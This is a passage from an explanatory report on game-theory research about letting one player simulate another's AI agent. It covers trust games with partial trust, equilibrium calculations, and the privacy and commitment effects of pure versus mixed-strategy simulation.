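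Another option is to let the robot draw at random but give Alice the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues use a related method in games where all the programs can simulate one another. Their programs are deterministic and read random numbers from two outside sequences, one shared by all players and one private to each. If a simulated program reads its private sequence, the simulating program receives a special symbol instead of an action, and its code can punish the other program. The test is whether a program reads its private numbers, because no general procedure can decide whether its output depends on them. This method also avoids Alice's difficulty with threats, since the punishment is in the code before the game starts. To copy it, she would have to let a program that Bob could inspect decide for her.

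### Why every equilibrium of the base game survives

An equilibrium of the base game survives pure-strategy simulation only if the value of information about Bob's action is at most the simulation cost c, whereas every equilibrium survives mixed-strategy simulation, whatever the cost. Kovařík and colleagues prove this.

For any equilibrium of the base game, Bob can send a single robot that plays his part, including any randomness. Alice's equilibrium strategy is already a best response to the robot's probabilities. Simulating it would only show her the probabilities she already expected, and she would lose c, so she has no reason to simulate. As long as she doesn't, each robot Bob could send gives him the same payoff as its strategy would in the base game, where his equilibrium strategy was already a best response, so he has no reason to switch robots either.

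In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium of the base game is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. With pure-strategy simulation, this is no longer an equilibrium if c is less than 1, because Alice would simulate Bob and win every time. With mixed-strategy simulation, it is still an equilibrium as long as Bob sends Uniform-bot. If he instead rolled a die and sent one of the three fixed robots, Alice would simulate to find out which. The proof therefore doesn't cover every way of producing the same overall probabilities, but one way is enough to preserve the equilibrium.

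In the trust game, pure-strategy simulation makes distrust harder to sustain, but mixed-strategy simulation does not. With pure-strategy simulation, an equilibrium in which Alice always Walks Out requires the robot to Cooperate at most 10 per cent of the time. With mixed-strategy simulation, the limit is 5/6, the same as in the base game. A robot that Cooperates 80 per cent of the time is therefore still not worth trusting, and paying $2,000 to simulate it would only confirm this.

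Morgan and Várdy found a similar contrast between contests and tournaments. With a single robot, mixed-strategy simulation is like paying to see a rival's predictable effort, while pure-strategy simulation is like paying to see the result, which also depends on luck.

For anyone deciding whether to allow simulation, mixed-strategy simulation also has the advantage that it can't remove an equilibrium of the base game in which two parties already cooperate, whereas pure-strategy simulation can, for instance by exposing a randomly chosen password. Even with mixed-strategy simulation, however, the players may move to a new equilibrium that is worse for them.

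### When Bob sees Alice's move before he acts

The failure in the trust game is a case of a more general theorem by Kovařík and colleagues. The theorem applies to any finite two-player game once the order of play is changed so that Alice moves first and Bob's robot sees her move before it responds. The robot may use only Pareto-optimal responses. A response is Pareto-optimal if, given Alice's move, no other response would be better for one player without being worse for the other. Under these conditions, mixed-strategy simulation adds no Pareto-improving equilibrium, whatever simulation costs.

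A robot in this game has a plan that gives a response, possibly random, to each move Alice could make. If she simulates the robot, she learns the whole plan, including its probabilities, and then makes her best move against it. The robot sees her move but doesn't know whether she simulated it.

The trust game meets these conditions, even though the two sides choose at the same time in the original story. If Alice Walks Out, the robot's choice makes no difference, so Bob loses nothing by having it act as if she had Trusted, and seeing her move wouldn't help the robot. Both of its responses to Trust are Pareto-optimal, because Defect is better for Bob and Cooperate is better for Alice.

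The proof begins with v, the highest payoff that Alice can guarantee herself. Each of her moves has a worst result among the allowed responses, and v is the highest of these worst results. In the trust game, Trust could lose her 100 and Walk Out always gives her 0, so v is 0.

Since all the allowed responses are Pareto-optimal, any response that is better for Bob is worse for Alice. His best response to any move is therefore the worst one for her. He always responds this way in the base game, so she makes her safest move and gets exactly v. A simulation equilibrium would have to give her more than v to improve on this.

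Now suppose that Alice sometimes simulates, and that one of the robots Bob sends would leave her with more than v after she did. Let m be the move she would make after simulating it. Bob can replace this robot with a harsher one, built as follows:

1. **After any move other than m,** the new robot gives the response that is most profitable for Bob. Since this is also the worst one for Alice, none of these moves gives her more than v.
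2. **After m,** the new robot chooses among its responses with whatever probabilities are best for Bob, provided that Alice still gets at least v. He has no reason to leave her more than that, because he could always gain by making the most profitable response a little more likely. She therefore gets exactly v.

If Alice simulates the new robot, m is still a best response, since it gives her v and no other move gives her more. When she plays m, Bob gets strictly more than before, because the old robot left her with more than v and the new one uses that surplus to raise his payoff. If she moves without simulating, he gets at least as much as before, whichever move she makes. The new robot is therefore better for Bob overall, so he would never have sent the old one.

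In equilibrium, then, every robot that Bob sends leaves Alice with only v − c if she simulates. She can get v by making her safest move without simulating, so she never simulates. This result is stronger than the theorem because it rules out every simulation equilibrium, including any that would benefit only one of the players. In the trust game, m is Trust and the harsher robot Cooperates 83.3 per cent of the time.

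Bob loses nothing by being harsh because his responses must be Pareto-optimal. Suppose he could also threaten to do something that hurt both of them, such as destroying Alice's records if she walked out. Whenever she walked out without having simulated, the robot would carry out the threat and he would bear part of the damage. He would have to weigh that loss against the benefit of frightening her when she did simulate, so the argument for harshness would no longer hold. The requirement doesn't make Bob selfish in every case, since he may still send a robot that Cooperates.

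The tie-breaking rule matters when several moves give Alice exactly v. Against the harsher robot she might be indifferent between m and a move that Bob likes less, and the rule ensures that she chooses m. Kovařík and colleagues admit that this may not be realistic, because she might break ties against Bob to push him towards a better offer, but they argue that he could generally respond by adjusting his probabilities very slightly. In the trust game, if she refused the 83.3 per cent robot, he could send one that Cooperated 83.4 per cent of the time. Trust would then be worth $80 to her, too little to cover a cost of $2,000. She would need a robot that Cooperated at least 85 per cent of the time to recover that cost. The rule also ensures that Bob has a best robot to send, because without it he could always do slightly better by moving a little closer to 83.3 per cent.

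The result depends mostly on the assumption that Bob sees Alice's move, which lets him reward one move and punish all the others. For example, Alice might also be able to entrust the robot with a smaller sum. If the robot could see the amount, it could steal every small sum and still cooperate 83.3 per cent of the time when given the full $100,000, so the smaller deal would be no safer for her. If it couldn't see the amount, it would have to treat both sums alike, and partial trust could then give Alice a reason to simulate.

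## When trust can be given in part

Mixed-strategy simulation fails in the trust game because Alice's only alternative to trusting a doubtful robot is to Walk Out. Kovařík and colleagues show that it can help if she has a good option in between. In their example, she can secretly register her business in a country with higher taxes but safer banks. The taxes halve the profit on both sides, and a robot that steals gets away with only a quarter as much:

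| | Robot Cooperates | Robot Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives Full Trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice gives Partial Trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice Walks Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The robot cannot tell Partial Trust from Full Trust, so it has to treat both in the same way.

Without simulation, the option to Trust partially makes no difference. Whether Alice Trusts fully or partially, Bob earns most from a robot that always Defects, so she does better to Walk Out, and both still get 0.

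### Where Bob stops cutting

If the robot Cooperates with probability p, Full Trust gives Alice 120p − 100 on average and Partial Trust gives her 35p − 25. Full Trust is her best response when p is above 15/17, or 88.2 per cent (the paper prints 88.3). Partial Trust is best from there down to 5/7, or 71.4 per cent, and below that she should Walk Out. Suppose she has simulated the robot and knows its probabilities, and breaks ties in Bob's favour as before:

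| Robot's cooperation rate | What Alice does after simulating | Alice's payoff, before the cost | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Full Trust | 20 | 20 |
| 95% | Full Trust | 14 | 24 |
| 88.2% | Full Trust (tie) | 5.9 | 29.4 |
| 88% | Partial Trust | 5.8 | 11.8 |
| 71.4% | Partial Trust (tie) | 0 | 14.3 |
| 71% | Walks Out | 0 | 0 |

As in the original game, Bob gains by lowering the rate from 100 per cent. But he stops at 88.2 per cent, because any further cut makes Alice switch to Partial Trust and reduces his payoff from 29.4 to 11.8. In the original game he could keep lowering the rate until she expected nothing. Here she still expects 5.9 when he stops, which is more than the $2,000 that simulation costs her.

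This profit doesn't by itself give her a reason to simulate, because Partial Trust also gives her 5.9 against the 88.2 per cent robot and saves the $2,000. If Bob always sent that robot, she would choose Partial Trust without simulating, and he could then earn 25 instead of 11.8 by sending a robot that always Defects. So in equilibrium he has to send a defecting robot some of the time, and she has to simulate often enough to keep him from doing so more frequently.

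### The equilibrium at a cost of $2,000

Suppose that Bob chooses between the 88.2 per cent robot and one that always Defects, while Alice chooses between Simulate and Partial Trust. At c = 2 the payoffs are:

| | 88.2 per cent robot | Robot that always Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Simulates | 3.9, 29.4 | −2, 0 |
| Partial Trust | 5.9, 11.8 | −25, 25 |

Compared with Partial Trust, simulating subtracts 2 from Alice's payoff every time and adds 25 when Bob sends a robot that always Defects. The two options are equally good for Alice when Bob sends that robot with probability 2/25, or 8 per cent.

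Let s be the probability that Alice simulates. The 88.2 per cent robot earns Bob 500/17 when she does and 200/17 when she doesn't. The defecting robot earns him nothing when she simulates and 25 when she doesn't. The two robots earn him the same on average when 500s = 225(1 − s), which gives s = 9/29, or about 31 per cent.

Alice's average payoff is 0.92 × 5.88 − 2, or about 3.4. Bob's is 25 × 20/29, or about 17.2. Without simulation both would get 0.

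In this equilibrium, Alice gives Full Trust only after simulating. Bob therefore benefits when she simulates the 88.2 per cent robot, because she then trusts it fully, which more than doubles his payoff. She needs to simulate only 31 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent under pure-strategy simulation in the original game, because simulation now raises Bob's payoff from the better robot as well as exposing the worse one.

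We still need to check that neither player would gain from an option left out of the small table. Alice could Walk Out and get 0, or she could give Full Trust without simulating the robot. Full Trust also gives her 5.9 against the 88.2 per cent robot, but it loses her 100 against the defecting one, so she would average −2.6. Both options are worse than 3.4.

Bob could choose any other cooperation rate:

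- **Above 88.2 per cent,** the robot earns him less whether or not Alice simulates. A fully honest one would average 13.1.
- **Between 71.4 and 88.2 per cent,** Alice gives it Partial Trust either way. The best rate for Bob in this range is 71.4 per cent, or 5/7, which earns him 14.3.
- **Below 71.4 per cent,** she Walks Out if she simulates, so Bob might as well Defect every time and average 17.2, as he already does with the defecting robot.

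The 5/7 robot is the most serious of these temptations. Alice would give it Partial Trust even after simulating it and seeing its probabilities, but she would never give it Full Trust. With these payoffs, Bob would lose about 3 by sending it.

### What the players get from it

The robot steals in about one deal in six. Alice simulates and then gives Full Trust in 28.6 per cent of deals. She loses the whole $100,000 this way in 3.4 per cent of all deals, a risk she knowingly accepted. In another 13 per cent, the robot steals from her under Partial Trust. She walks away from a defecting robot in 2.5 per cent. In the remaining 81 per cent, the robot Cooperates, but mostly under Partial Trust, where the profit is half as large.

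The result is much better than no deal and much worse than pure-strategy simulation would achieve. The 2023 theorem of Kovařík and colleagues on pure-strategy simulation also covers the game with Partial Trust. The old equilibrium survives in this game unchanged, because against a robot that Defects 2 per cent of the time, Partial Trust is worth only 9.3 to Alice, well below the 17.6 she already gets. At c = 2, the best equilibrium payoffs are:

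| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed-strategy simulation, without Partial Trust | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed-strategy simulation, with Partial Trust | 3.4 | 17.2 |
| Pure-strategy simulation, with or without Partial Trust | 17.6 | 20 |

For any cost c at which the equilibrium exists, Alice's payoff is (100 − 21c)/17. It approaches 5.9 as simulation becomes nearly free and reaches zero at c = 100/21, or about $4,760. Above that she would rather Walk Out. (The appendix to the 2025 paper gives a formula that would put the limit at about $6,670, but the formula subtracts odds where it should subtract probabilities. At $5,000 Alice would already be losing money.)

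Bob's payoff is 17.2 at any simulation cost for which the equilibrium exists. If he could openly commit to the 88.2 per cent robot, Alice would always give it Full Trust, and he would get 29.4. Unlike under pure-strategy simulation, he falls well short of this commitment payoff even when the simulation cost is close to zero, because Alice still gives only Partial Trust 69 per cent of the time. The difference arises because Alice is indifferent between Full and Partial Trust for the 88.2 per cent robot, although Bob does much better with Full Trust. When she hasn't simulated Bob's robot, the few defecting robots are enough to make Partial Trust her better choice.

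After a simulation, the same tie is assumed to go in Bob's favour. This assumption matters little, because a robot that Cooperated 88.3 per cent of the time would make Full Trust worth $55 more to Alice than Partial Trust, at little cost to Bob. The margin only has to make Alice choose Full Trust over Partial Trust, whereas in the original game it had to cover the simulation cost.

Alice and Bob may still fail to reach this equilibrium. Alice can always Walk Out if Bob sends only one kind of robot and it Cooperates at most 71.4 per cent of the time, and simulating such a robot would gain her nothing. At c = 2, the only possibilities are this bad outcome and the equilibrium above. If Alice has been walking out and begins to experiment with Simulate and Partial Trust, Bob earns more from the 88.2 per cent robot than from a defecting one if she simulates at least half as often as she trusts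 partially. In the original game with pure-strategy simulation, she had to simulate more than four times as often as she trusted blindly. But more than a third of Bob's robots must now be the 88.2 per cent kind before simulating leaves Alice better off, compared with a tenth being cooperative in the original game.

Near the equilibrium, the players' incentives tend to push them back towards it. If Bob sends too many defecting robots, Alice does better by simulating more, which makes the 88.2 per cent robot more profitable for Bob than a defecting one. Kovařík and colleagues regard the equilibrium as evolutionarily stable, though players who adjust by trial and error could overshoot repeatedly before they settle.

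### The general theorem

The example belongs to a class that Kovařík and colleagues call generalised partial-trust games. Bob has two actions, Cooperate and Defect. Alice can Walk Out, which gives both players 0, or choose among one or more levels of trust. At every level:

- Alice gains if Bob Cooperates and loses if he Defects.
- Bob gains if he Cooperates and gains more if he Defects.

With a higher level of trust, both players gain more if Bob cooperates, but if he defects, Alice loses more and Bob gains more. A technical condition rules out ties in which Alice could replace one level of trust with a random mixture of two others and change Bob's payoff without changing her own. In every game that meets these conditions, Alice always Walks Out in equilibrium if she can't simulate Bob.

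Whether simulation can help depends on the ratio of Alice's possible gain to her possible loss. At least one lower level of trust must have a better ratio than Full Trust:

u_A(T, C) / −u_A(T, D) > u_A(FT, C) / −u_A(FT, D)

Here T is the lower level of trust, FT is Full Trust, and C and D are Bob's two actions. In the example, Partial Trust gains Alice 10 and risks 25, a ratio of 0.4, while Full Trust gains her 20 and risks 100, a ratio of 0.2. The higher the ratio, the less reliable a robot has to be for Alice to break even. It must be reliable 5/7 of the time under Partial Trust and 5/6 of the time under Full Trust. The condition therefore requires some form of trust that is worth giving to a robot too unreliable for Full Trust.

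Lending a smaller sum on the same terms would not satisfy this condition. If Alice could lend $50,000 for half the profit, she would stand to gain 10 and lose 50, so the ratio of gain to loss would still be 0.2. She would break even at a cooperation rate of 5/6, as with the full amount, so Bob could lower the rate to 5/6 and leave her with no expected gain. Alice could get the same average result by tossing a coin to choose between Full Trust and Walk Out. The foreign registration helps because it cuts her possible loss by three quarters but her profit by only half.

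The theorem states that if some level of trust meets this condition, and Bob earns enough by cooperating under Full Trust, then mixed-strategy simulation introduces a Pareto-improving equilibrium. It has the same form as in the example. As the robot becomes less reliable, Alice moves down from Full Trust through the levels that are worth using. Let PT be the next one below Full Trust, and let p* be the cooperation rate at which she is indifferent between the two. Bob usually sends the robot with rate p* and sometimes one that always Defects. Alice simulates with probability s and otherwise chooses PT. The formulas are:

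p* / (1 − p*) = [u_A(PT, D) − u_A(FT, D)] / [u_A(FT, C) − u_A(PT, C)]

probability of the defecting robot = c / −u_A(PT, D)

s / (1 − s) = p* · [u_B(PT, D) − u_B(PT, C)] / u_B(FT, p*)

In the last line, u_B(FT, p*) is Bob's average payoff when Alice gives Full Trust to his usual robot. With the payoffs above, the right-hand sides are 75/10, 2/25 and 9/20, which give the 15/17, 8 per cent and 9/29 found earlier.

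The proof generalises this reasoning. The robot with rate p* makes Alice indifferent between Full Trust and an option that is better for her than walking out, so it leaves her a profit. If c is low enough, the defecting robots are too rare to cancel that profit or to make her prefer even less trust. The last step is to show that Bob doesn't prefer some robot in between, which depends on his payoff from Full Trust.

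### When Bob would rather settle for less trust

Bob has to lose enough when Alice falls back from Full Trust to Partial Trust. The following example was calculated for this report and does not come from the paper. Suppose Full Trust gives Bob only 11 if the robot Cooperates and 26 if it Defects, compared with 10 and 25 under Partial Trust, while Alice's payoffs stay the same. The game still meets every condition in the definition, and the ratios of gain to loss are unchanged.

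The 88.2 per cent robot now earns Bob 12.8 under Full Trust and 11.8 under Partial Trust. The 5/7 robot earns him 14.3 whether or not Alice simulates, because she gives it Partial Trust in either case. He therefore prefers the 5/7 robot however often she simulates, and the equilibrium no longer holds. No other simulation equilibrium replaces it. Alice expects 0 from Partial Trust with the 5/7 robot, so she has no profit to pay for a simulation, and both players again get nothing.

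Kovařík and colleagues derive an exact condition for Bob not to deviate in this way. For each level T below Full Trust that Alice would use, let p_T be the lowest cooperation rate at which she would still choose T. The equilibrium holds if and only if, for every such level,

u_B(T, p_T) / u_B(FT, p*) ≤ p_T / p*

provided that c is low enough. In the original example, the left side is 14.3/29.4, or 0.49, and the right side is 0.81, so the condition holds comfortably. With payoffs of 11 and 26 the left side rises to 1.12. The 88.2 per cent robot would have to earn Bob at least 17.6 under Full Trust for the equilibrium to survive. Kovařík and colleagues also give a simpler test that is sufficient but stricter than necessary. It would require Full Trust to pay Bob at least 35 for cooperating, so the original example, where it pays him 20, fails the simple test and passes the exact one.

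With several levels of trust, it is worth checking the condition for each. To illustrate their definition, Kovařík and colleagues use a game with these levels:

| | Robot Cooperates | Robot Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Highest trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Middle trust | 10, 10 | −20, 20 |
| Lowest trust | 5, 3 | −1, 6 |
| Walk Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The lowest level is so safe that Alice would still accept a robot that steals five times in six. By the formulas, Bob would average 15.29 in the theorem's equilibrium but could get 15.31 by sending that robot, so the exact condition narrowly fails. This matters little here, because at c = 2 the game has a very similar equilibrium in which the bad robot Bob occasionally sends steals five times in six instead of every time, and both players still gain.

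Insurance is a clearer example of why Bob's payoffs must also fall when Alice is more cautious. Suppose, again as a separate calculation, that she can buy a policy that leaves her with 10 if the robot Cooperates and −25 if it Defects, the same as under Partial Trust. The insurer pays for most of the theft, so Bob still gets 20 or 100. He can then lower the robot's probability of Cooperating from 88.2 per cent to 5/7 (about 71.4 per cent), and Alice will still deal with it under the policy. This raises his expected payoff from 29.4 to 42.9, while she expects 0 and has no reason to simulate. The definition excludes this case because it requires Bob's payoffs to fall along with Alice's level of trust. This gives designers of such interactions a reason to limit what the robot can take rather than compensate Alice afterwards.

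### If Bob can see how far Alice trusts him

The whole gain depends on the robot not knowing whether Alice gave it Full or Partial Trust. If it could tell, Bob would have it steal whenever she gave Partial Trust and Cooperate 5/6 of the time when she gave Full Trust. Alice would then lose 25 every time she gave Partial Trust, and her only useful alternative would again be to Walk Out. The theorem on a fully informed Bob then implies that mixed-strategy simulation adds no Pareto-improving equilibrium.

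Many ordinary forms of partial trust are visible in this way. In the standard trust game, one player receives some money, for instance $10 in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), and chooses how much to send to the other. The experimenters triple that amount, and the recipient decides how much of the result to return. The recipient can see how far the sender has trusted him. A robot in his place could keep every small sum and share only large ones, so the sender could not use a small sum as a safe alternative. This is why Alice registers her business abroad in secret.

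Even a small leak can ruin the arrangement. Suppose the robot recognises Partial Trust with probability r and never mistakes Full Trust for it. It steals whenever it recognises Partial Trust and otherwise Cooperates with probability p. Partial Trust is then worth 35p(1 − r) − 25 to Alice. A direct calculation with the payoffs of the main example shows that her profit disappears once r reaches 1/7, however cheap simulation is. If simulation costs $2,000, her profit disappears when r is about 9 per cent.

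Bob also loses from such a leak, since his payoff falls from 17.2 to 0 when the equilibrium disappears. He would therefore do better with a robot that cannot recognise Partial Trust. But he would have to convince Alice of this before she decided whether to simulate, because once she is looking at a particular robot, he earns more from one that can recognise it.

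## When simulation harms one player or both: commitment and privacy

In the trust game, only Alice's doubt about what Bob's robot will do keeps them from a good deal. In other games, the players may be rivals, or Bob may need to keep something secret from Alice. Simulation can then hurt Bob, Alice or both, and the harm often depends on which kind of simulation she has.

### Zero-sum games: Alice gains and Bob loses

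In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues use the example of a guessing game in which Bob's robot and Alice each pick a whole number from 1 to N. If the numbers match, Bob pays Alice 1, and otherwise she pays him 1. With N = 10 and no simulation, both pick at random. Alice wins one time in ten, so she averages −0.8 and Bob averages 0.8.

Suppose she can now use pure-strategy simulation at a cost of 0.2. She learns the robot's number and matches it every time, which gives her 0.8 and Bob −1. She will simulate at any cost below 1.8, and Bob can't prevent this because she would see any number he picked. Compared with the game without simulation, he loses 1.8 and she gains 1.6, with the 0.2 difference being the cost of simulating.

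The same is true of all zero-sum games under pure-strategy simulation. If Alice gets v and Bob gets −v in the equilibrium of the base game, then at any simulation cost, every equilibrium of the simulation game gives her at least v and him at most −v. Alice can't do worse because she can always choose not to simulate and play as before. When she doesn't simulate, she plays a best response to Bob's overall strategy, which leaves him with −v or less. When she does simulate, she can choose the response that is worst for him against each of his actions, so he still gets at most −v.

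Mixed-strategy simulation, by contrast, changes nothing in a zero-sum game if Alice must give up any payoff to simulate. Bob can send a single robot that plays his safest mixed strategy, such as picking each number with probability 1/10. Even if Alice knows those probabilities, she can't hold him below −v. She can guarantee herself v without simulating. Their payoffs add up to zero minus whatever she gives up, so if she simulated, at least one of them would get less than they can guarantee. She therefore never simulates.

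### The commitment game: Alice loses

It is more surprising that simulation can hurt the player who has it, even though nobody forces her to use it. This happens in what Kovařík and colleagues call the commitment game. With pure-strategy simulation at a cost of 0.2, the payoffs are:

| | Robot plays Left | Robot plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
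| Alice Simulates | 1.8, 1 | 0.8, 2 |

Without the last row, Left is better for Bob than Right whatever Alice does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). Alice knows this and plays Down, so she gets 2 and he gets 1.

Bob would prefer that she play Up and he play Right, which gives him 2. He can't get this by playing Right, because she doesn't see his choice and keeps playing Down. But if she simulates his robot, she will respond to Right with Up, so simulation lets him influence her choice.

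This leads to a new equilibrium in which Bob plays Right 90 per cent of the time and Left 10 per cent, while Alice plays Up and Simulate equally often. Up and Simulate each give Alice 0.9 on average, while Down would give her only 0.2. Bob gets 2 from either action. Alice's payoff is now less than half of what it was originally, and Bob's has doubled.

An extra option can't hurt someone who is deciding alone, since she can ignore it. But Bob chooses his robot based on what he expects Alice to do, and she can't convince him that she will ignore the option to simulate. Once he mostly plays Right, she would only hurt herself by insisting on Down. She would do better to give up the ability to simulate, openly and for good, before he builds the robot. He would then have no reason to play Right, and her payoff would return to 2.

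The original equilibrium survives alongside the new one, so simulation makes this loss possible but not certain. At a simulation cost of 0.2, Alice has no reason to simulate unless Bob plays Right more than 20 per cent of the time. In a third equilibrium, Bob plays Right exactly 20 per cent of the time, and Alice plays Down and Simulate with equal probability. She gets 1.6 and he gets 1, which leaves her worse off than in the original equilibrium and him no better off.

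The less Alice pays to simulate, the less Bob has to deviate before she starts doing it. If simulation is free, even the smallest chance that he will play Right by mistake makes Simulate better for her than Down. If someone pays her to simulate, she does it every time, Bob always plays Right, and the original equilibrium disappears.

Slight errors in the simulation might protect Alice, as Bagwell's result on noisy observation suggests. But mixed-strategy simulation protects her completely even without such errors. Suppose Bob's robot plays Left with probability ℓ. After simulating it, Alice plays Up if ℓ is at most 1/3 (breaking the tie in his favour) and Down if it is higher. Within each range, Bob earns more from a higher ℓ, whatever Alice does, so he sends only robots with ℓ = 1/3 or ℓ = 1. Down is a best response to both, so simulating would lower her payoff without giving her useful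 information, and she never does it. The only outcome is then the original one, in which Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1. Bob's incentive to adjust his robot's probabilities, which ruined cooperation in the trust game, protects Alice here.

### When the players disagree about which equilibrium is best

The commitment game has a clear outcome without simulation. Other games have several equilibria even without it, so the effect of simulation depends on which one the players would otherwise have reached.

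In Battle of the Sexes, for example, Alice and Bob want to meet but prefer different places. If they meet, the one whose favourite place it is gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they don't meet, both get 0. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, so they meet less than half the time and average only 0.67 each.

Suppose someone pays Alice a small amount to use pure-strategy simulation, so she always does. Bob will send his robot to his favourite place, and she will follow it there. Ignoring the subsidy, she gets 1. That is worse for her than meeting at her favourite place, better than if they had both chosen at random, and the same as meeting at his favourite without simulation.

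When simulating reduces Alice's payoff by 0.2, the result is better for her. Meeting at either place is still an equilibrium, but a new equilibrium replaces the random one and is better for both players, giving Alice 1.6 and Bob 1. In it, Bob's robot goes to Alice's favourite place 80 per cent of the time. Alice goes there without simulating half the time and simulates the other half.

Kovařík and colleagues put Chicken in the same group, but it is worse for Alice. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can Swerve or go Straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 0, and if neither does, they get −10. Without simulation there are again three equilibria. Either driver may be the one who always swerves, or each may go Straight one time in ten, which gives both −0.1 on average. If Alice always simulates, Bob sends a robot that goes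 Straight, and she has to swerve. That gives her −1, the worst she could have had in any equilibrium of the base game, so a subsidy for simulation can never help her. (The 2023 paper describes the random equilibrium in all these games as worse for both players than either of the others. This is true of Battle of the Sexes but not of Chicken.)

Threat games work in much the same way. One player demands something and threatens to harm them both, and the other decides whether to give in. If Bob makes the threat, he can send a robot that is certain to carry it out if Alice refuses, and she will give in once she has simulated it. If Alice makes the threat, Bob can send a robot that never gives in, so she gains nothing by threatening it once she has simulated it. Bob benefits from being simulated in both cases. An organisation that expects to face extortion should therefore be cautious about acquiring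 the ability to examine other people's agents, and might gain from having its own agents examined.

In some games with several equilibria, both players prefer the same one. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but each can safely hunt hare alone. If Alice always simulates, Bob can send a robot that hunts stag, knowing that she will see it and join in. The worse equilibrium, in which both hunt hare, then disappears.

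### The joint project game: both lose

In all these games, at least one player can gain. Kovařík and colleagues also give an example in which pure-strategy simulation harms both players. Alice proposes a joint business to Bob. If he accepts, it succeeds and each earns 100. Bob then puts his share into an account protected by a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ (456,976) possibilities. Alice can leave the account alone or try to guess the password. If she guesses correctly, she ends up with 200 and Bob with −10, because he has wasted his time. If she guesses wrongly, she goes to prison and gets −999, while Bob ends up with 123 because he enjoys seeing her caught.

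Without simulation, Bob chooses the password at random. Guessing is worthwhile for Alice only if she is at least about 92 per cent sure of the password, but her chance of guessing correctly is about one in half a million. So she leaves the account alone, and both keep their 100.

Pure-strategy simulation reveals the password. With it, Alice could double her payoff by stealing Bob's share, so if he were sure to accept, she would simulate at any cost below 100. Bob anticipates this and turns the project down. If Alice can wait until Bob has accepted before deciding whether to simulate, he always refuses, and both get 0.

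If Alice has to decide beforehand whether to simulate, he can't always refuse. If he did, she would stop paying for simulation, and it would then be safe for him to accept. At c = 2, he accepts 2 per cent of the time and she simulates 10 times out of 11. She averages 2 and he averages 0. They lose almost all of a joint profit of 200, although Alice never wanted to lose the project and might have sincerely promised not to steal.

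Unlike in the trust game, cooperation here depends on Bob choosing his password at random. If Alice could predict the password, she could steal his money without simulating him, so there is no equilibrium in which he accepts the project and always uses the same password. Pure-strategy simulation removes his only protection by showing Alice which password he chose.

Under mixed-strategy simulation, the password is safe. Alice finds out only what she already knew, that the robot draws each password with probability 1 in 456,976. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and both still get 100.

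As in rock-paper-scissors, however, the robot has to make the random draw itself. If Bob writes the password into the program, or the program produces "random" letters from a starting number stored in its code, either kind of simulation will reveal the password.

### A game in which only mixed-strategy simulation helps

In the joint project game, mixed-strategy simulation merely does no harm. Kovařík and colleagues (2025) prove that in some other games it adds a Pareto-improving equilibrium but pure-strategy simulation does not. They start from the game in which Alice can choose Full Trust, Partial Trust or Walk Out, and make two changes.

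In the modified game, either player can Opt Out at the start, which gives both of them −200, less than any outcome of the original game. After the original game, Bob has to lock away the amount x by which his payoff exceeds −200, and his robot picks one of three passwords to protect it. If Alice guesses the right one, she gains x + 1 and Bob loses x + 1, where the extra 1 stands for her satisfaction and his annoyance. If she guesses wrong, she loses 2(x + 1) and he loses nothing.

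Three passwords are enough because the penalty for a wrong guess is so large. If Bob chooses at random, Alice loses x + 1 on average by guessing, and she gains only if she thinks one password has a probability above 2/3. A successful theft leaves Bob slightly worse off than if he had Opted Out, which would have given him −200. Suppose Alice gives Full Trust and the robot Cooperates, so that each has 20 and x is 220. If she then guesses the password correctly, she ends up with 241 and Bob with −201. The same holds after every other outcome. Even if she Walks Out, Bob has 0 and x is 200, so a theft still leaves him with −201.

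The three versions of the game turn out as follows when simulation costs less than 0.1, or $100:

- **Without simulation,** the best the players can do is the old equilibrium in which Alice Walks Out. Both get 0.
- **With pure-strategy simulation,** Bob Opts Out at least 90 per cent of the time, and neither player can average more than about −155.
- **With mixed-strategy simulation,** the partial-trust equilibrium still exists. At a cost of 0.05, it gives Alice 5.8 and Bob 17.2.

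Under pure-strategy simulation, Bob opts out so often because Alice would simulate every time if he took part with a probability greater than c. She would be certain of the password whenever he took part, and stealing his money always makes her at least 1 better off, so she would gain more from simulating than it cost her. Bob would then get −201 whenever he took part, and would do better to Opt Out. Under mixed-strategy simulation, every robot he sends picks its password at random, so Alice leaves the account alone and the game goes on as if the password stage didn't exist.

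The construction is artificial, especially the penalty of 200 for staying away from a deal that Alice can leave without penalty, but it is enough to settle the theoretical question. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that neither kind of simulation is stronger than the other at improving the outcome. A hidden random draw lets Bob conceal a theft in the ordinary trust game, but here it protects his money. The choice between them therefore depends on what the robot would use its random numbers for.

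### Trade secrets and bargaining limits

Mixed-strategy simulation protects only what the robot decides at random and at the last moment, which excludes most business secrets. Bob's robot may use a trading method that took him years to develop and stays the same every day. If Alice can read the robot's code to check whether it is honest, she may also be able to copy the method and invest her money without him. Kovařík and colleagues mention privacy and trade secrets among the reasons someone might refuse to be simulated, but their model leaves this out because Alice learns only how the robot will play the game.

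Bob may also want to hide his bargaining limit. Suppose he and Alice haven't yet agreed how to divide the profit of $40,000, and he would go ahead for as little as $5,000. If she finds this figure in the robot's code, she can offer him $5,000 and keep the rest. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, in which one party sets the terms and, if it knew everything about the other, would leave it with no more than it could get by refusing. The party with the secret can choose whether to disclose evidence about itself, but in some equilibria it ends up worse off than if it had no evidence to disclose.

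If Bob builds the robot for this deal alone, he can defend himself well by programming it to refuse anything below $39,000. If Alice simulates it, she will see that she has to offer $39,000 or lose the deal, so Bob benefits from her simulating it, as in the commitment game. This defence is less useful for a robot that negotiates with hundreds of customers, most of whom never simulate it. They will make ordinary offers, and a robot with a false limit will turn down deals that Bob wanted. Such a robot needs to contain his true limit, or information that a careful reader could use to work it out.

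### Whether limited disclosure solves the problem

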